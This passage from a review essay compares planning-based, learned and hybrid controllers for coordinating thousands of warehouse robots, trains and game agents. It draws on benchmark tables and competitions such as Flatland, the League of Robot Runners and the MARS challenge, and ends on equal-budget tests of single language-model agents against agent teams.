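*Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WPPL, the planner that won the 2023 League of Robot Runners competition, which combines the two ideas. PIBT first produces a rough plan for the whole window. A repair search then picks a small group of robots, deletes their paths, plans new ones around the other robots' paths and keeps the result if the total cost falls. Several processor threads repeat this until time runs out. The returns diminish quickly. When Choe raised the number of repair rounds from 2,500 to 40,000 on the 10 per cent random map, throughput rose by 3 per cent and computing time by a factor of 6.4.

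Repair can even lower throughput, because a better plan for the next 15 steps may send robots into a jam that forms later. With 8,000 robots in a warehouse, WPPL completed 5.89 goals per step and plain PIBT 10.37. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues then changed only the weights on moves between cells. They favoured one direction in each row and column by giving it a lower weight, alternating directions like one-way streets, and adjusted the weights by hand where queues formed. WPPL's throughput rose to 31.34 and PIBT's to 30.07. The new weights multiplied WPPL's throughput by about five and PIBT's by about three. With those weights, the repair search added only 4 per cent.

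A fixed one-way system suits regular aisles better than city streets. For irregular maps, TrafficFlow plans a guide path for each robot, penalizing cells that many other guide paths cross and moves against the traffic. PIBT then moves the robots along these paths where it can. On the Berlin map, this raised throughput from 14.92 to 27.12 but increased the time per step from 7 to 229 milliseconds.

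Arita and Okumura's planner, LLLG, guides each robot over only its next few steps, but accounts for the timing of other robots' moves. It had the highest throughput on the 10 per cent random map (54.80), but fell below PIBT in the warehouse (17.57). Arita and Okumura found a similar weakness in their own tests, and suggest it occurs because the guidance doesn't reach the far end of a long corridor, where another robot may be about to enter. This fits Qu and colleagues' theory that a controller can ignore distant agents only if their influence fades with distance, which it hardly does in a corridor one cell wide.

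### Learned policies that lean on planners

Early learned controllers relied mostly on the network. In *PRIMAL2* (2020), each robot ran a copy of the same network on its local surroundings, with no central computer. The network was trained on maps with only eight robots, using both reinforcement learning and imitation of a central planner. Jiang, Wang and colleagues point out that most learned methods of this kind would perform worse than PIBT.

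Later systems used the network for less of the task. Follower plans each robot's route with a classical search and uses a network to follow it. It beat PIBT on small maps with up to 192 robots. In OnlineGGO, PIBT moves the robots, and the network only sets the cost of each move according to recent traffic. Corrections cannot pass back through PIBT to the network, so OnlineGGO trains the network with an evolutionary method, which simulates the whole fleet with many variants of the network and shifts the weights towards the variants with the highest throughput. OnlineGGO is therefore a modular controller whose only learned part is trained on the final outcome.

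SILLM, the system in *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots*, trains its network on intermediate labels instead. Each robot runs a copy of the same network on the 11-by-11 block of cells around it. Robots within view of each other exchange messages of 32 numbers, and each copy places a neighbour's message at that neighbour's position on its local map. The network also receives estimated distances to the goal and outputs a proposed move, and PIBT resolves any collisions.

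To create the labels, the current controller plans 15 steps for hundreds of robots, and WPPL's repair search improves the plan over 5,000 rounds. The network then learns to imitate the first moves of the improved plan. The researchers can repeat the cycle with the better network. They report that imitation worked better than their own attempt at reinforcement learning.

The distance estimates mattered as much as the network. One version of SILLM uses plain shortest distances, another adds a fixed one-way system, and a third uses TrafficFlow's guide paths. In Choe's warehouse tests, the one-way version completed 42.25 goals per step and the plain version 27.27. On the 20 per cent random map, the one-way version completed 32.53 and the plain version 44.09. An engineer therefore has to choose the right traffic rule for each map, since a poor choice can reduce the number of goals completed by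 about a third.

### One field for all robots

Choe's own policy is the real example given earlier of a divided controller trained end to end. It uses no planner during training or operation. A convolutional network processes the entire map once per time step, whatever the number of robots. Its 21 input layers include the robots' positions, last moves and directions towards their goals, as well as the obstacles and a sample of likely routes. It outputs the shared field, which gives every cell a score for waiting and for each of the four moves, at each of the next four steps.

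For each robot, the route operator starts from a reference distribution P⁰, which depends only on the map and the robot's goal and favours short routes. It then uses the shared scores to reweight every possible four-step route ξ:

Q(ξ) ∝ P⁰(ξ) · exp(S(ξ)/τ).

S(ξ) is the sum of the scores along the route, after a small adjustment for the direction of the robot's goal, and τ is a learned constant. Suppose the reference gives each of two routes a probability of 50 per cent, but one is congested and its scores add up to 2τ less. The odds in favour of the clear route become e² to 1, so its probability rises to about 88 per cent. The probability of each first move is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that begin with it.

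The allocation step deals with cases where several robots are likely to choose the same cell. If three robots each give a cell a probability of 0.8, the expected demand is 2.4 robots for one place. The procedure in effect raises a penalty on the cell until the expected demand falls to about one. This lowers the probability more for a robot with a good alternative than for one whose other moves all lead away from its goal. A separate penalty applies to entering a cell whose occupant will probably move the opposite way.

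Each robot then takes its most probable move. Some moves still conflict, and the simulator cancels them. If two robots try to swap places, both wait. If several try to enter an empty cell, the lowest-numbered robot gets it. The policy alone therefore doesn't guarantee that robots won't collide, and a real warehouse would need another component to enforce these rules.

Choe trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with the number of completed goals as the only task reward. Each run used about 205 million simulated steps and took 12 to 13 hours on one graphics card. The policy has only 39,621 trainable parameters, with 39,615 in the network and six in the route operator and allocation step. All of them are trained together, but a designer chose the form of the field, the four-step routes and the rule of one robot per cell.

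The distances to every goal are also calculated in advance rather than learned. For the warehouse, this took 17.5 seconds and 5.5 gibibytes of memory, and the memory grows with the square of the number of free cells. The distance tables assume a fixed layout, so a newly blocked aisle would make them wrong until someone rebuilt them.

### Results with 10,000 robots

The table gives the goals completed per time step in Choe's tests, with the computing time per step in brackets. The SILLM results are for the best of the three versions on each map.

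| Method | Warehouse | Berlin | Random, 20% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-field policy | 42.31 (8.4 ms) | 32.99 (8.7 ms) | 47.52 (7.2 ms) |
| SILLM, best version | 42.25 (13.1 ms) | 30.02 (299.8 ms) | 44.15 (364.3 ms) |
| WPPL | 42.79 (1,808.8 ms) | 19.86 (1,186.7 ms) | 34.28 (1,506.3 ms) |
| OnlineGGO | 32.22 (2,419.7 ms) | 26.15 (3,087.4 ms) | 41.72 (3,164.0 ms) |
| TrafficFlow | 27.45 (199.1 ms) | 27.12 (229.3 ms) | 39.62 (286.1 ms) |
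| PIBT | 19.07 (7.4 ms) | 14.92 (7.0 ms) | 30.19 (7.0 ms) |
| Follower | 8.52 (2,629.4 ms) | 8.78 (3,903.0 ms) | 26.53 (2,528.1 ms) |

Three very different designs tie on the warehouse map, probably because little room for improvement remains. With the shared-field policy, robots there completed on average 94 per cent of the goals they could have reached if each had been alone on the map. On the Berlin map the figure was 62 per cent, so differences between the methods are easier to see. The shared-field policy completed 10 per cent more goals there than SILLM and 66 per cent more than WPPL.

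Some of the conditions favoured SILLM, which had trained on a smaller copy of each target map, while the shared-field policy had never trained on any of the six. The shared-field policy received each robot's next goal in advance, which SILLM does not, but replacing those goals with random ones changed throughput by less than 0.3 per cent. Follower was at a disadvantage because its network had trained only on mazes. The timings come from different hardware, since the shared-field policy ran on a graphics card and WPPL on eight processor threads. Choe designed one of the competing methods and ran all of them, so a test by an outside group would be stronger evidence, especially for differences of a few per cent.

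The top row also combines two policies, one trained on warehouse and sorting layouts and the other on random maps, street plans and layouts with a narrow passage. The warehouse-trained policy reached only 7.22 goals per step in Berlin. When Choe trained a single policy on both kinds of map with the same training budget, it reached 41.64 in the warehouse and 31.77 in Berlin. Much of the warehouse-trained policy's low score in Berlin was therefore due to its training maps.

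### What the structure adds

Choe also removed parts of the policy and retrained the rest with the same reward and number of training updates. The last row instead uses the original policy with the field switched off and no retraining.

| Version | Warehouse | Berlin | Random, 20% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 42.31 | 32.99 | 47.52 |
| One-step routes instead of four | 40.06 | 30.23 | 45.99 |
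| No allocation step | 40.77 | 18.76 | 44.81 |
| Network scores moves directly, no route operator | 39.07 | 27.46 | 43.56 |
| Shortest-path reference and allocation only | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Of these versions, the one without a route operator is the closest to a monolithic network. It completed 8 per cent fewer goals than the full policy in the warehouse and on the random map, and 17 per cent fewer in Berlin, where it still slightly outperformed TrafficFlow. Choe trained the different structures on the same reward for the same number of updates, which provides part of the comparison missing from the volleyball studies. But the version without a route operator kept the allocation step and still received goal directions and sample routes as inputs, so a network without any of these might do much worse. Choe also didn't train the parts separately, so the results don't show what joint training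 contributed.

The allocation step matters more as crowding increases. On the 20 per cent random map, removing the step barely changed throughput with 6,000 robots (30.2 goals per step instead of 30.6) but nearly halved it with 12,000 (27.85 instead of 54.47).

The longer routes seem to help robots form one-way traffic. In a smaller warehouse with 400 robots, Choe measured the probability that neighbours in narrow passages would head towards each other. It fell from 7.16 per cent with one-step routes to 4.34 per cent with four-step routes, and throughput rose from 8.38 to 9.17. In one passage that Choe examined closely, almost all the robots travelled the same way. Nobody had programmed this direction, and it could change with the traffic. Training on throughput appears to have produced a flexible version of the rule that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand.

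### From a hundred robots to 20,000

The policy was trained on maps with 64 to 160 robots, so even the 10,000-robot tests were a large extrapolation. Choe also compared it with RHCR on 128 small random maps with 8 to 64 robots. The policy reached 95 to 99 per cent of RHCR's throughput, for example 2.17 goals per step against 2.29 with 32 robots. A planner that searches explicitly still has a small advantage when there are few robots and enough time.

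Choe tested a policy with 2,000 to 20,000 robots on a 256-by-256 map without retraining it. The policy had the highest throughput of the methods compared at 16,000 robots, but its throughput fell sharply at 20,000, when robots filled 38 per cent of the free cells. With 20,000 robots and the standard allocation budget, it reached 32.6 goals per step even with a faster form of the allocation procedure, compared with 47.8 for SILLM with guide paths.

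The cause was probably that competing claims linked robots into large groups. If robots A and B want one cell, and B and C want another, a decision about A affects C. In training, the largest such group had about four robots on average. With 20,000 robots it had 3,641, and the allocation step needed many more rounds to settle the claims. Tripling the rounds and letting robots choose again after a cancelled move raised throughput to 48.0, at 61 milliseconds per step compared with 465 for SILLM. With 16 times the original number of rounds, the three training runs gave 40.0, 54.9 and 67.5, so performance at this density depended heavily on chance in training. A policy that has learned to handle groups of four can apparently control thousands of robots as long as the groups stay small.

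In extreme crowding, the older design, OnlineGGO, completed more goals than the shared-field policy. With 1,000 robots on a small warehouse map of 1,091 free cells, OnlineGGO completed 5.59 goals per step, compared with at most 3.94 for the shared-field policy.

A network that covers the whole map does not necessarily transfer to larger teams. Tang, Xiong and colleagues describe *RAILGUN* as the first centralised learned policy for path finding. It also uses a convolutional network, which they trained to imitate a planner. Its published tests used up to 256 robots. When Choe ran it with 10,000, it completed at most 0.01 goals per step. Two of its inputs, the robots' index numbers and the distances to their goals, were far outside their training range. Rescaling them raised throughput to between 1.2 and 5.6 goals per step, so a poor choice of inputs explains part of the failure.

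The standard tests last 2,500 or 3,200 steps, which can be too short to show congestion that builds slowly. Over 10,000 steps in Paris, the shared-field policy's average fell from about 33 to 23.4 goals per step, as robots jammed what seem to be large cul-de-sacs. Versions that Choe retrained with smaller adjustments towards the end of training kept their throughput steady. Total goals also don't show how evenly the goals are spread among robots. In Berlin, about 63 in 10,000 robots reached no goal in 2,500 steps. The reward counts only the team's goals, so it falls little when a few robots reach none.

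### Planners written by a coding agent

In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) adjusted a program's code instead of a neural network's weights. A language-model coding agent proposed changes to a planner, tested them in simulation, analyzed the failures and tried again, with occasional directions from people. The finished program didn't use the language model, so the model added no delay while the robots were running.

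The first test used a competition map with 819 free cells. The controller had to assign tasks as well as plan paths, and robots took time to turn. The agent built the controller from existing PIBT, WPPL and task-assignment code. Its first attempt with 800 robots completed only 54 tasks in 2,000 steps. Having waiting robots turn in advance towards their next move raised the total to about 2,400, and comparing more plans and simulating their consequences raised it above 4,000. The final program averaged 4,253 tasks, 35 per cent more than the better of two leading competition entries on the same hardware. With 100 to 700 robots, the gain was 7 to 11 per cent. The search took 42 hours and cost about $700, but the program needs tuning for each new map.

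The second case was a warehouse simulation run with software from the logistics company KNAPP. Its 65 robots turn, brake and lift. The new planner, CGAR, completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 for KNAPP's tuned planner, a gain of 58.9 per cent. KNAPP employees helped write the paper, so the baseline is less likely to have been badly configured. CGAR's gains on five other layouts ranged from 18.5 to over 600 per cent, but these gains are poor evidence because KNAPP had not tuned its planner for those layouts. This search took 178 hours and cost about $4,800.

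CGAR has two layers. The upper one proposes movements and contains all the rules for raising throughput. The lower one permits a movement only if its path is clear and a plan still exists for returning every robot to a set of parking positions. There is at least one more parking position than there are robots, so the parked robots can shuffle like tiles in a sliding puzzle to let any one of them through. If the oldest goal remains unfinished for too long, the lower layer stops normal traffic, parks the robots and shuffles them this way to let the robot with that goal through. Eder and colleagues prove that the robots never collide and that every goal is eventually completed unless someone withdraws or replaces it. The proof assumes that the program performs its checks correctly and that the layout meets several conditions.

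This is a strong argument for a well-placed interface. The coding agent could rewrite the upper layer for days without endangering the guarantee, whereas changing the weights of a monolithic network could affect everything. The agent could also alter task assignment and routing together and keep the changes that raised the number of completed orders. The method therefore optimizes a single final objective, which is the main advantage of end-to-end training, but still produces ordinary code.

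As the agent dealt with one special case after another, it produced what Eder and colleagues call "monolithic implementations that are challenging for developers to audit or modify". They propose adding a complexity penalty to the search or having the agent tidy the code periodically.

### Robots that turn, brake and run late

In the 10,000-robot tests, a robot can go north on one step and east on the next without having to turn first. This simplification can change which method has the higher throughput. Without one-way guidance, WPPL had almost three times PIBT's throughput on a warehouse map when robots could move in any of four directions without turning. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues made each quarter turn take one step, WPPL's throughput was 43 per cent lower than PIBT's.

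*Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more realistic simulator called LSMART. Its robots have a top speed of two metres per second and turn at 45 degrees per second, so a quarter turn takes as long as crossing four one-metre cells at full speed. Messages arrive late, movements take uncertain amounts of time, and the robots keep driving while the planner works. A separate module records which robot should pass through each cell first and makes the others wait, even if that robot is late. Users can replace the modules that decide when to plan, which goals to include, how to plan and what to do when planning fails.

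After the change, windowed planning still achieved or tied for the highest throughput in every comparison with methods that planned full paths, because it failed less often within the time limit. The best planning schedule depended on crowding. Short windows and frequent replanning worked best with few robots, while larger fleets did better with longer windows and less frequent planning. For each new plan, the planner has to predict where each moving robot will be when that plan begins, and errors in these predictions can build up when replanning is frequent.

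When every planner finished in time, the more realistic ones, which accounted for turning, had higher throughput than those that ignored it. But the extra calculation made them start failing at smaller fleet sizes than the simpler planners. Finding the best possible paths instead of good ones made little difference.

Yan and colleagues also tried guide paths as a fallback when the main planner failed, but they were never the best option. This is weak evidence about TrafficFlow, because the fallback followed the failed planner's colliding paths instead of routes chosen to avoid traffic.

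LSMART's tests used up to 2,000 robots and only search-based planners. Choe leaves turning to future work. Jiang, Wang and colleagues ran SILLM in a mock warehouse, but with only 10 real robots alongside 100 virtual ones. The rankings at 10,000 robots are therefore good evidence about congestion on a grid, but weaker evidence about how physical robots would perform. CGAR's 58.9 per cent gain accounts for turning, braking and lifting, though with only 65 robots.

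## Open competitions between rival designs

A researcher who runs every method in a comparison usually knows how to tune only one or two of them well. Competitions reduce this problem because each team tunes its own method, while the organisers write the rules and keep the test cases hidden.

Teams in open competitions differ in skill, free time and computing power, and they choose their own methods. A planner may win because the best programmers chose to write planners. A winning entry proves that its design can reach a certain score, but a design that did poorly might have scored higher with a stronger team or a later deadline.

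### Trains on a simulated railway

Flatland is a simplified railway on a grid, developed by the Swiss Federal Railways and the competition platform AIcrowd to study how to reroute trains after a breakdown. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes the edition of the competition held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Each train must reach a target station. It can move forward, turn at a switch or stop, but cannot reverse, so two trains that meet head-on block the track for the rest of the run. On most maps, trains also break down at random, as often as once every 250 steps on average, and then stand still for 20 to 50 steps.

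The score for a map with n trains is essentially

s = 1 − (t_1 + … + t_n) / (n · t_max),

where t_i is the number of steps train i takes to arrive and t_max is the time limit. A train that never arrives counts as taking the full t_max. If the limit is 400 steps and the trains take 100 on average, the map is worth 0.75 points.

The organisers prepared 410 maps, with the number of trains rising from one to 6,256. Each entry ran through the maps in order on four processor cores, with ten minutes to plan at the start of each map and ten seconds for each later step. The run ended after eight hours, or earlier if the entry timed out ten times in a row or got fewer than a quarter of the trains to their destinations at some map size. The final score was the sum over all maps, so a slow controller lost points on the later maps it never reached.

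| Entry | Approach | Score | Trains that arrived | Maps attempted | Trains on the largest map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 | 3,256 |
| JBR_HSE | Learning (1st) | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 | 1,006 |
| Netcetera | Learning (2nd) | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 | 181 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Learning (4th) | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 | 181 |

The winning planner ranked the trains by priority and found each one a path that avoided the paths already planned. It then improved the plan with the same kind of repair search as WPPL. When a train broke down, the planner replanned the trains that were due to use the same switches and crossings after it. It also planned only some of the trains at the start and the rest later, which kept the network from filling up.

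Most of these refinements mattered little. A basic version, with prioritised planning and a simple rule that kept trains in their planned order after a breakdown, scored 282.6, which was 68 points more than the best learning entry. Everything the team added afterwards brought another 15 points. These later additions therefore do not explain the gap, although the team's fast C++ code probably helped.

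JBR_HSE gave every train a copy of one network, which made a decision whenever the train reached a switch. The network received a description of the tracks ahead, as a tree up to three branches deep, and messages from nearby trains. The team trained all of this end to end, with rewards for progress and arrival and a penalty for deadlock. It then separately trained a second network to predict whether a train would arrive. Any train whose predicted chance of arriving was below a threshold was held back; the threshold started at 92 per cent and fell during the run. The best "learning" entry was therefore a modular controller, with one part trained end to end and another trained on its own labels.

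The other learning teams also relied on hand-written coordination. Netcetera gave right of way to the train that conflicted with the most other trains, and MARMot-Lab-NUS let only one train at a time into each cluster of switches.

Laurent and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to central search, which can find coordinated manoeuvres that trains with local views miss. They add that one deadlock can set off others, and that the teams struggled to decide what a train should observe. When they ran the four entries for 90 hours without the usual stopping rules, all did very well on small maps, with some exceptions for MARMot-Lab-NUS. Scores began to fall at around 18 trains. JBR_HSE had trained on fairly small maps, and the team warned that its performance might drop on larger ones.

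The winner, however, planned for one train at a time, given the trains before it, rather than searching all combinations of the trains' moves. This is much like the sequential choice that Amato describes. A learned controller could do the same, but none of these three did, so Flatland compared a central planner with learned policies that mostly acted on local information.

The 2021 edition, which added timetables, ended with a wider gap between planners and learned controllers. *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (2022) reports that the best learned entry scored 27.9, far below the best planner. The paper also presents a new learned controller that uses central control and a network designed for tree-shaped observations. It scored 125.3, comparable to the planners in second and third place. An improvement of more than fourfold so soon after the contest suggests that the entrants had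 not come close to the limits of learning.

### The League of Robot Runners

The League of Robot Runners, sponsored by Amazon Robotics, began in 2023 with the lifelong path-finding task from the previous section, except that a quarter turn takes a robot one step. Teams controlled between 100 and 10,000 robots on ten hidden test cases. They had 30 minutes to study each map beforehand and one second per step to plan for the whole fleet. A team's score on each case was its throughput divided by the best throughput any team achieved.

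The competition had three tracks. Overall Best added up the ten scores of a single submission. It let a planner run past the time limit, but the robots stood still until it finished. Fast Mover enforced the limit strictly. Line Honours counted the cases on which a team had the best result, even if those results came from different submissions.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues won the first two tracks with WPPL and came second in Line Honours. They scored 9.755 out of 10 in Overall Best, and the runner-up scored 9.502. As far as they know, the teams in second and third place also used search, mainly by planning each robot's path independently or by resolving conflicts between paths one at a time.

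The winners adjusted WPPL to each case. They changed the length of the planning window, added hand-made traffic rules on most maps, and disabled some of the robots in three of the ten cases to relieve congestion. With 800 robots on 819 cells, they dropped the repair search and used PIBT with tuned movement costs. Their throughput in that case was 81 per cent of the best team's, their only weak result.

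Holding agents back helped in both contests. The leading Flatland teams all limited the number of trains on the tracks, and none of the four entries above left that decision to a network trained on the final score. A shared reward is a weak signal for teaching an agent to stay out, because one agent's absence has little effect on a large team's result.

But the two wins for planning are not independent. Jiaoyang Li was on both winning teams, and both entries used the repair search Li had helped develop. Learned policies have also improved since 2023. Choe's shared-field policy matched WPPL in the warehouse and beat it in Berlin, though on a grid where turning took no time.

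The next edition, in 2024, added task assignment. According to www1.ru's *Russian Scientists Win International Robotics Competition* (2025), 50 teams made 1,513 submissions, and HSE University students Egor Yukhnevich and Artem Brezhnev, led by the researcher Anton Andreychuk, won every category. Eder and colleagues describe the top two entries in the combined track, No Man's Sky and Kitty Knight, as expert-engineered. Andreychuk also publishes learned path-finding policies, so unfamiliarity with machine learning is unlikely to explain his hand-written approach.

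When Eder and colleagues reran both entries on one 32-by-32 map, the ranking depended on the number of robots. With 100 robots, Kitty Knight completed 687 tasks and No Man's Sky 645. With 700 robots, No Man's Sky completed 2,611 and Kitty Knight 1,280. The choice of test cases can therefore decide which of two planners wins, and presumably also whether a planner beats a network. Hand-written methods kept improving after the contest. *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) extends PIBT to consider several actions at once, which suits robots that have to turn. Combined with repair search and traffic guidance, the extended method outperformed the winners of both editions.

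The 2026 edition began delaying robots at random to imitate mechanical faults and late messages. Chen (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*, lists three tracks. In the execution track, the organisers supply the task scheduler and the path planner, and teams write only the policy that deals with delays. In the scheduling track, teams write the scheduler and the organisers supply the other two parts. In the combined track, teams write all three parts, so it is the only track open to a controller that replaces them with a single network.

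The contest closed on 22 July, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 7 August. In October, Eder and colleagues wrote that the archives of editions after 2024 were not yet public. The 2026 edition cannot add to the comparison of designs until the winning programs are available for study.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

End-to-end training had its best-known competitive successes in 2019, in two video games. One was Dota 2, in which two teams of five players compete and each player controls one hero. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, ran five copies of one network with the same weights, one for each hero. The copies did not send each other messages, but they received nearly the same observations because teammates in Dota share what they can see. OpenAI first rewarded each hero for its own results, which eased the credit assignment problem, and gradually moved to rewarding all five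 for the team's results.

An early version of OpenAI Five lost two exhibition matches of Dota 2 to strong human teams in August 2018. In April 2019, the system beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. These games allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded some items that let a player control extra units.

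OpenAI's paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), lists the functions that stayed scripted: the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, control of the courier that delivers items, and the choice of items to hold in reserve. The game's software also worked out each hero's path to wherever the network sent it. Even this system therefore had interfaces between the network and other software, which carried out its movement orders and made some decisions separately.

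OpenAI's system trained on about 45,000 years of play over ten months. At 7.5 decisions a second, that is roughly ten trillion decisions for each hero position. JBR_HSE capped its Flatland training at ten billion steps, about a thousandth of that. OpenAI needed some of its training because it changed the game version and the network along the way. A new copy trained from scratch with the final settings took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it beat the original in more than 98 per cent of games.

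In StarCraft II, a single player commands a whole army and the economy that supplies it. DeepMind's AlphaStar did this with one network acting as a central controller. There were around 10^26 possible actions at each step, but the network didn't have to list every joint action because it chose the type of action first, then the units to carry it out, then the target.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against a league of other agents, some of which trained only to exploit its weaknesses. In matches revealed in January 2019, early versions beat two professionals 5–0 each, though another version lost a live game to one of them. The final system, described in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the official server. DeepMind did not script any of its strategy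 but did give it summaries of human opening moves to follow, and the game steered individual units around obstacles, as it does for human players.

Each early agent trained on up to 200 years of play in 14 days. For the final system, DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days on 32 specialised processors each. Neither company entered a rival design under the same budget. The matches show that end-to-end training can produce expert teamwork, but not whether a more modular controller would have needed less experience.

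### Robot arms and robot footballers

*Advances and Innovations in the Multi-Agent Robotic System (MARS) Challenge* (Kang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest held at NeurIPS 2025 with several kinds of simulated robots. In the planning track, each system received an instruction and an image of a household scene, chose which robots to use, and wrote a plan of up to ten steps. The top two entries had contrasting designs.

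The winner, EfficientAI, scored 0.893 with a single planner, a model that takes both images and text as input. The team generated many plans with the model, used a judging model to select the better ones, and trained the planner on those. At test time the planner produced several plans and chose among them by vote. TrustPath AI came second with 0.858. It used three modules: one selected the robots, one wrote the plan, and one checked the plan for errors. The team trained the first two on separate data. The third-placed team scored 0.722.

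A difference of 0.035 between two teams with different training data is too small to favour either structure. Kang and colleagues credit TrustPath AI's division with reducing invented or impossible steps, but do not compare it with an undivided version. The metric also rewards close agreement with an expected plan, including its first few steps, and does not measure whether robots could carry out a team's plan.

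The control track did measure that. Teams had to control two, three or four simulated arms directly from camera images and other sensor data, and could generate as much training data as they liked. Each task ran 100 times.

| Task | MMLab@HKU × D-Robotics | INSAIT | RoboStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cube in a cup (two arms) | 57% | 13% | 15% |
| Strike a cube (two arms) | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Place shoes (three arms) | 0% | 2% | 1% |
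| Stack cubes (four arms) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The winning controller, Combo-MoE, has a separate expert network for every possible group of arms. For example, one expert handles arm two alone and another handles arms two and three together. The team trained the experts separately, froze them while training a router to combine them, and then trained everything together. Training for HCSP, the drone volleyball controller, also began with separate skills and ended with joint tuning. INSAIT, the runner-up, trained an independent policy for each arm. The policies coordinated only through their observations of the shared workspace, without exchanging messages.

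Combo-MoE's lead came almost entirely from one task with two arms. With three arms, the results were 0, 2 and 1 successes in 100, so close that their order could easily be due to chance. The design also scales badly in theory, because N arms need 2^N − 1 experts, which is 15 for four arms and 1,023 for ten.

Kang and colleagues blame the failures on action spaces that grow exponentially with the number of arms. This can be only part of the reason, because INSAIT's design also failed, and it needs just one more policy for each extra arm. The tasks differed in their objects and movements as well as in the number of arms, so the contest cannot show how much of the drop came from team size.

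RoboCup, the annual robot football tournament, tests teams on real machines. In July 2026 in Incheon, South Korea, two teams of humanoid robots played eleven against eleven for the first time, and B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0 (The Next Web, *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup*, 2026). *Who won the Robot World Cup?* (robotsandstartups, 2026) calls the match unofficial. The same German teams met in the final of the middle-size division, which B-Human won 6–0 (RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League, *Results 2026*, 2026).

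Both sides in the eleven-a-side match used robots from one manufacturer, Booster Robotics, as did 38 of the 59 humanoid teams at the tournament. Shared hardware makes a football result a better test of software than it used to be. B-Human has for many years published its code for earlier robots, which has separate modules for vision, localisation, behaviour and movement that exchange fixed data structures. A team with a modular tradition can therefore win at eleven a side, but no comparable end-to-end team took part in the match, so the score is weak evidence about which design is better.

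### Simulators, rules and time to plan

The contests differed in how much simulated practice was available, how accurately a program could predict the result of a move, and how much time it had to choose one. These differences might explain who won.

| Contest | Simulated practice | Predictability | Time to decide | Winning design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatland 2020 | Open to all teams | Exact apart from breakdowns | 10 minutes, then 10 seconds per step | Central planner |
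| Robot Runners 2023 | Open to all teams | Exact | 1 second per step | Central planner |
| Dota 2 | About 45,000 years | Hidden, adapting opponents | A fraction of a second | Copies of one network |
| StarCraft II | Up to 200 years per early agent | Hidden, adapting opponents | A fraction of a second | One network for the army |
| MARS control track | Unlimited data | Difficult contact between objects | Not the main constraint | Experts trained apart, then together |

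The explanation that best fits the results is how predictable each environment was. A planner has to work out what each move will lead to, which it could do almost perfectly in Flatland and the League of Robot Runners. In Dota 2, it would have had to predict the actions of five opponents who are often out of sight.

Fast simulation seems necessary for end-to-end training to win, but it is not enough. OpenAI's simulated games together ran about 54,000 times faster than real time. Warehouse grids are also quick to simulate, so Choe could train a policy in half a day on one graphics card. Planners still won the 2023 League, so either the entrants had not yet found the right learned design or few of them had tried. In the MARS control track, teams had all the data they could generate, but none stacked the cubes.

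The League's time limit favoured planners because answering in less than a second earned no credit. In Choe's tests, WPPL took more than a hundred times as long per step as the shared-field policy, so a limit of 10 milliseconds would have ruled out WPPL but not PIBT. In Flatland, by contrast, Netcetera's learned controller used up its eight hours on maps with 181 trains, while the planner went on to maps with 3,256.

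The random delays in the 2026 League make events less predictable but leave the basic task unchanged. If planners had an advantage because they could predict exactly, learned entries in the combined track should have come closer to them than in 2023, especially on the test cases with the most frequent delays.

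## Tests of language-model teams at equal budgets

A warehouse controller has to move however many robots the warehouse has. With language models, the designer chooses the number of agents, because one model can usually attempt the whole job alone. A team is therefore worth building only if it does better than a single agent.

In a language-model team, the modules are agents and the interfaces between them are text messages. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, tools and context (the text it can draw on while it works). The alternative is a single agent that holds the whole task in one context. By the data-processing inequality, this agent has at least as much information about the task as an agent that receives only a message about it, but it has to find what it needs in a longer text.

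The analogy with robots has limits. A lone language-model agent takes one action at a time instead of choosing among millions of combined moves, so these tests can't show which design copes better with a large joint action space. The agents in a team are also usually copies of one model, and in most tests they have had no training in working together. Most of the evidence is therefore about dividing the work rather than joint training.

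Budgets matter because three agents can produce three times as much text as one, and the extra text may be the reason if the team does better.

### One agent against four kinds of team

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; extended 2026). It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, all given the same prompts and tools. In the independent team, three agents work separately and a last step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to three sub-agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds. In the decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its sub-agents can also exchange some messages directly.

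Kim and colleagues ran these five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The table gives the average share of tasks completed. The three scores marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
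| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 (centralised) | about 0.55 (independent) |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.347 (decentralised) | about 0.21 (independent) |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.664 (decentralised) | about 0.56 (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 (hybrid) | 0.170 (independent) |
| Software repair | 0.522 | 0.511 (hybrid) | 0.444 (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.350 (independent) | 0.278 (centralised) |

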